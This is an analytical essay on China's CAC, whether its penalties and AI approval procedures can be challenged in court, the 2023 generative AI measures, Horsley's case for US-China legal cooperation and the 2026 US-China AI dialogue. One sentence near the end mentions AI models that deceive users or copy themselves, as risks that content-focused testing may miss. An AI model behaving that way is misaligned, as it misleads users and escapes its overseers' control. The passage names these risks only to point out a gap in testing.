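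There is a case for withholding names. Wang Ruixue, in *论行政处罚决定有限公开规则*, argues that publishing a penalty has become a disguised punishment of a company's reputation, and that Chinese agencies publish far more decisions than the Administrative Penalty Law was meant to make public. The law requires publication only for decisions with a certain social impact. By that standard, the CAC may well be right to withhold a small software company's name. The argument is much weaker for DiDi, because the company's name and the size of the fine were already public and only the reasoning was secret.

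### Can anyone sue it?

On paper, a company can challenge a penalty. The draft procedures required every penalty decision to state how and by when the company could apply for reconsideration or sue, and the final procedures keep both rights. Chinese lawyers assumed companies could use these rights. In *《网信部门行政执法程序规定(征求意见稿)》需关注的9个问题*, Wang Yuwei and Zhao Lei advised companies that they could dispute a cyberspace office's jurisdiction during the investigation or later in court.

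Horsley found very few lawsuits against cyberspace offices and none against the central CAC. In 2019 a Harbin court ruled that the city's internet information office was not an administrative organ and that the plaintiff could not sue it. But in 2020 a Shanghai court heard an appeal from someone who had asked that city's office for information. The office had answered the request and apparently did not dispute that it was a proper defendant. The plaintiff still lost because the court held that the office did not have to disclose the information.

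The Harbin ruling is more direct evidence because the court decided the question of status. The Shanghai case mostly shows how one office chose to behave, although the court named the office under both its state and Party titles and still considered the request. Two local rulings cannot settle the central CAC's status.

The main reply to Horsley is that a merged body should count as an administrative organ whenever it performs state functions. After the 2018 restructuring, the State Council told the Party's propaganda department that this principle applied to merged bodies that carry out statutory duties in their own names. Information they produce in that work should then be open to disclosure requests. Some Chinese scholars agree.

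The text of the Administrative Penalty Law gives the reply some support. Article 2 defines administrative penalties as penalties imposed by administrative organs, so a regulator that imposes them while denying that it is an administrative organ needs another legal basis. A statute can provide one by authorising other organisations with public functions to impose penalties, but the Administrative Litigation Law lets people sue over those organisations' acts too. On this reading, the CAC's position within the Party structure would not protect its fines from legal challenge.

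Horsley accepts that the principle is gaining ground but doubts that it works for the CAC. The principle only works if state functions can be distinguished from Party functions and the merged body follows administrative procedures when it performs state functions. The CAC does not publish how it works with the Party commission above it, so outsiders often cannot tell whether it acted for the state or the Party. The CAC has also ignored the disclosure duties that the State Council's principle would impose. In August 2022 Horsley wrote that the CAC "would appear" not to be an administrative agency formally. By November she stated flatly that neither the CAC nor its local counterparts were administrative organs. The first wording is better supported, given the Shanghai case and the State Council's principle.

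Creemers described the CAC to Kuo as both a state institution and a Party body and did not rank one above the other. He and Horsley later wrote about the CAC in the opening chapter of *The Emergence of China's Smart State*, which Creemers edited with Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight. According to Jian Zhang's review of the book, the chapter attributes the CAC's rapid rise to resources from the central leadership and to the growing need to police online content and protect users' data. It presents the CAC as still evolving and having to balance national security against economic growth. Zhang doubts that the CAC has overtaken the propaganda department or the economic planning agency in practice.

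Even if the courts accepted the CAC as a defendant, they could not review some of its decisions. Data security reviews are final by law, and Horsley thought cybersecurity reviews might be too. A company that disagrees with the CAC's assessment of a planned data export can only ask the CAC itself for a reassessment. A company therefore has the best chance of contesting a fine from a local office, and almost no way to challenge the reviews that can stop a foreign listing or a data transfer.

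## What does the argument imply for AI rules and US–China cooperation?

Horsley has published almost nothing on China's AI rules. She has studied the CAC, which writes most of them, and her 2020 paper on legal cooperation mentions AI in a list of subjects that need international rules. Her questions about legal basis, procedure and remedies fit the AI rules well, but the answers extend her method and are not views she has stated. She has, however, argued at length for cooperating with China on law.

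### How China began regulating AI

The CAC first regulated particular uses of AI. At the end of 2021, it issued rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online. Rules on "deep synthesis", meaning artificially generated text, images, sound and video, followed in November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT.

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the main tool these rules share, an algorithm registry. A developer whose algorithm could influence public opinion must tell the government how it trained and deployed the algorithm, name the datasets and submit a security self-assessment. The registry then publishes a shortened version of this filing. The 2021 rules also let users switch off recommendations and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests.

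Users have these rights only against companies. In DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021), Creemers noted that the draft did not address algorithms used by government bodies, and that the maximum fine for ordinary violations was 30,000 yuan (about US$4,600), which is trivial for a large platform. The maximum was this low because a ministry's own rule ranks too low in China's legal hierarchy to impose a larger fine for business violations. The final rules raised the maximum to 100,000 yuan.

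### The generative AI measures

On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, and took comments until 10 May. The final text came out in July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but seven agencies issued the final version, including the economic planning agency and the ministries for science, industry and policing.

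The table draws on the comparison by Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final measures of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use | Services offered to the public; research and internal use are exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Provider must take suitable measures |
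| Training data | Provider must ensure it is truthful, accurate and objective | Provider must take suitable measures |
| Model produces banned content | Provider must retrain it within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Security assessment before launch | All services offered to the public | Only services that could influence public opinion |
| User breaks the rules | Provider must suspend or end the service | Provider may warn the user or limit functions |

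Many of these changes match objections that specialists raised during the comment period. In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University questioned whether the draft was meant to cover research. She also warned that the data requirements would make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble large enough datasets. Kimball Chen objected that language models learn patterns and cannot tell truth from falsehood. Two lawyers at Covington & Burling asked whether "the public" included business customers. The final text dealt with all of these points.

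Toner also objected that it was impractical to hold a developer responsible for everything other companies' apps produce with its model, but the final measures still treat a company that offers its model through a programming interface as a provider.

The match does not prove that public comments caused the changes. The CAC did not publish the comments or explain which ones it accepted. Angela Zhang attributes the softer text to hard bargaining between the CAC and other agencies, in which officials who wanted to develop AI won out over those who wanted tight control. Her explanation fits the change from one issuing agency to seven. It also fits the timing, since the economy was weak and the leadership wanted to reassure investors. The comments may still have helped, since a ministry arguing for a lighter rule could have cited them.

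Horsley's best examples of influential public comments come from the legislature, which normally publishes a draft after each of its first two readings. *Will Engaging China Promote Good Governance?* (Horsley 2017) describes how the first draft revision of the Environmental Protection Law tightly restricted which groups had the right to sue polluters. After public consultation, the final law in principle gave about 700 organisations that right, and readers could follow the change from draft to draft. The generative AI measures had only one public draft, so the most important discussions probably took place in private.

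### What can a rejected provider do?

A provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Angela Zhang calls this a licensing requirement. If she is right, its legal basis is doubtful, because the Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating licences by departmental rule.

The CAC avoids the problem by calling the process an assessment and a filing. A separate provision of the generative AI measures requires providers to obtain a licence wherever a law or State Council regulation calls for one, which implies that the drafters did not consider their own procedure a licence. The label matters to applicants because an agency that refuses a licence must give written reasons and explain how to appeal, and it normally has 20 working days to decide. The measures include none of these protections for the assessment.

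A start-up that applies but never sees its chatbot on the list of approved services could argue that the procedure is in substance a licence and demand reasons. It could also apply for administrative reconsideration, but appeals against a central department go back to the same department, so the CAC would review its own decision.

The start-up could then try to sue. A court would have to accept the CAC as a defendant, which is uncertain given the CAC's position in the Party structure, and accept that withholding approval is an act courts can review. Even then, the court could only decline to rely on the measures in that case, not strike them down. The start-up would also have a good reason not to sue, because it would need the same regulator's approval for its next model.

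A provider that is already operating has more protection, because the notice and hearing rules of the 2023 enforcement procedures apply if a cyberspace office wants to fine it. The safeguards are therefore weakest for the decision that matters most to a new company, whether it can enter the market.

It is hard to tell how often the CAC turns providers away. Angela Zhang cites Baidu's founder as saying that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models by January 2024 and that about 40 had approval. Many of the others may not have needed approval, because the measures exempt models for internal or business use.

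### What has changed since 2023

Approvals have become much more common. The CAC counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of 2024, and more than 600 by November 2025. The procedure does not keep most serious developers out, but the counts don't show how the CAC treats the applicants it rejects.

The CAC has also continued to write a new rule for each new use of AI. In December 2025 it published draft measures on AI services that imitate human personality and form emotional bonds with users, and it accepted comments until 25 January 2026. Among other things, the draft would require providers to step in when a user shows signs of dependence.

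China has been slower to pass a general AI law. Sheehan expected one in 2023, and the State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not for 2025. Instead, the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It gives AI regulation a basis in national law but creates no right of appeal for providers.

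The amendment's penalties have more immediate effect. The regulator can now fine a company that fails to stop banned content up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, a hundred times the maximum in the algorithm rules. The generative AI measures refer violations to the Cybersecurity Law, so AI providers face these fines too. The amendment gave the regulator more power but did little to help anyone challenge how the regulator uses it.

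### The American comparison

American rulemaking looks similar at the start. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule and takes comments. It must then explain the final rule and respond to significant objections. If it doesn't, or if it exceeds the powers Congress gave it, a court can strike the rule down. In January 2025, for example, a federal appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules because the commission lacked the authority to make them.

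American agencies have more reason than the CAC to take comments seriously, because a court can strike down a whole rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, while the CAC risks mainly criticism. But the Act's comment requirement does not cover military and foreign affairs, and Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which matter more to Beijing than most American rules, are therefore among the hardest to challenge under the Act.

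### Horsley's case for cooperation

Horsley made her case in two papers. The first appeared in January 2017, when many China specialists had concluded that decades of engagement had failed because China was growing more repressive. She replied that they had overlooked reforms in how China is governed, some of which drew on American practice.

Her main example is notice and comment. For years American trade officials pressed China to keep its promise to the World Trade Organization (WTO) to allow time for comment on trade measures, while the US Commerce Department and private companies showed Chinese officials how American agencies consult the public. China gradually adopted the practice and extended it to bills in its legislature, something the US Congress does not do with its own bills. It wrote a 30-day comment period into its procedures for laws in 2015 and for government rules in 2018.

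The OGI Regulations also drew on local Chinese experiments and the American Freedom of Information Act. Horsley reported that central and provincial bodies answered nearly 600,000 requests for information in 2015. Such requests helped open up government budgets, which had been state secrets. But people won only about 10 per cent of their lawsuits over disclosure, and the authorities detained some people who made requests.

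It is hard to know how much of this China would have done anyway. In her 2020 Brookings paper, Horsley says that domestic pressures largely drive Chinese legal reform. Her evidence supports the modest claim that American exchanges gave Chinese reformers models to use when the leadership already wanted change.

The 2020 paper adds that ignorance of Chinese law produces bad American policy. The US Trade Representative's office criticised China for not publishing certain opinions and notices, which the office wrongly described as binding. The office also failed to tell Congress that China had adopted the 30-day comment period it had agreed to. Horsley says American officials misunderstood the social credit system as well.

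AI rules are easy to misread in the same way. Someone who took the April 2023 draft for law would have believed that Chinese chatbots had to be truthful, which Sheehan thought might be impossible. The final text dropped that requirement, and Sheehan had to add a note to his July 2023 paper saying the new version was "significantly less restrictive". He also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing the rules as meaningless because the Party can ignore them. Companies, he points out, build their products to comply.

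Horsley recommended reviving the official legal programmes that had worked, with regular contact between staff on both sides. She wanted the agenda to include subjects China cares about, and the people who actually make decisions to take part, including senior Party officials where necessary. She listed AI, autonomous weapons, data flows and cybersecurity among the areas that needed rules-based frameworks. She did not want the programmes to be based on the belief that the United States could change China or its one-party state.

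### Three objections

That last condition is Horsley's answer to the charge that engagement failed. Engagement did fail to make China democratic, but if the aim was better procedure in ordinary government, the comment periods and disclosure rules are real results. Procedures can also weaken, as they did when the second consultation on the Private Economy Promotion Law was skipped. Since 2017, restrictions on foreign NGOs have also closed many of the channels once used for exchanges.

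A second objection is that China does not keep its promises. Horsley concedes that it has at times flouted international law and its WTO commitments, and that its legal promises are less reliable because it deals with perceived enemies outside the law. She wants American officials to make sure agreements are enforceable under Chinese law. This could work for promises about what companies must do, but it offers little protection when the party-state itself must comply.

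Later events weakened one of Horsley's examples. In 2015 Xi accepted a norm against stealing trade secrets by hacking, and in 2017 she praised China's cooperation on it. In December 2018 the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with such thefts, and American officials accused China of breaking its commitment. No Chinese citizen or company could have enforced that commitment in court, and the US could detect violations only through its own intelligence work.

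The third objection is that China's AI governance weakens rights, as the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang argued in 2026. The rules give this argument considerable support. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and the deep synthesis rules require content to follow the correct political direction. Even if a Chinese regulator enforced these rules more fairly and predictably, it would still be enforcing censorship.

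Horsley's approach does not fully resolve one problem, which is that better procedure can protect a company from an arbitrary fine but cannot make a ban on political speech legitimate. American officials could reasonably help China with appeals or public consultation and still refuse to help it write content rules. Separating the two kinds of help is harder for AI than for pollution or food safety, because the CAC assesses political content and other risks in the same procedure.

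### Angela Zhang's different argument for dialogue

Angela Zhang also wants more dialogue, but while Horsley sees Chinese law as improving and wants to help it along, Zhang thinks international rules could make up for some of what it lacks. She thinks the generative AI measures offer the Chinese public "little protective value" and are mainly a signal to investors and officials that the state wants the industry to grow. In her view, the rules are strict about content and lenient about most other risks, competition pushes companies to neglect safety, and the government tends to react late and then forcefully, as it did with COVID-19.

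Zhang also argues that American export controls work against this goal, because they push China towards self-sufficiency and leave Washington knowing less about Chinese AI. She wants the United States to reconsider them. Horsley commented on a draft of Zhang's article, but that does not mean she agrees with it.

If Chinese agencies stop following their own procedures, Horsley's argument weakens, but Zhang's becomes stronger because weaker domestic safeguards make outside rules more necessary. Zhang's argument also depends less on trust in Chinese institutions, because even rivals with bad laws share an interest in avoiding an accident.

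### Official talks in late 2026

The Biden administration held one round of talks with Beijing about AI risks in Geneva in 2024. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two governments agreed to new talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told him that the talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That prospect supports Zhang's point about information, but it also gives Beijing a reason to be guarded.

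The first session of the US–China AI dialogue took place in September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, except that the White House's uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

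In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, listed what the November round should settle. The two sides needed to agree on a definition of a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and what would happen if one side failed to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

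US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports his speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails, because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The dispute over chips continued, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts saw new American restrictions as a test of the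 improved relations. Washington is therefore trying the dialogue Zhang recommends without the export policy change she thinks it needs.

The claim that engagement failed to change China matters little for these talks, since an incident channel does not require China to become more liberal. Doubt about whether China will keep its promises matters much more, especially for the military commitment. Military decisions fall well outside the ordinary administration that Horsley considers law-governed, and neither side has an obvious way to check what the other does.

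Horsley's advice is most useful on testing before release. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The CAC already runs a compulsory procedure for many public services in China, so Horsley's advice to involve the real decision-makers would mean including the CAC as well as trade officials. American negotiators would also need to know what the procedure tests. When Zhang wrote, it mostly covered content, so a Chinese model could pass without anyone having checked whether it could deceive users or copy itself.

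An incident channel also depends on domestic law. A government can pass on a warning only if it learns of the incident, so each side needs rules that make developers report serious failures quickly. For China, applying Horsley's method would mean checking whether that duty appears in a binding rule or only in a policy notice, and which office must act on the report. She also warned in 2020 that Chinese negotiators may use talks to "buy time" without conceding anything. Agreed definitions and reporting deadlines would be early evidence that the AI talks are more than a delaying tactic.
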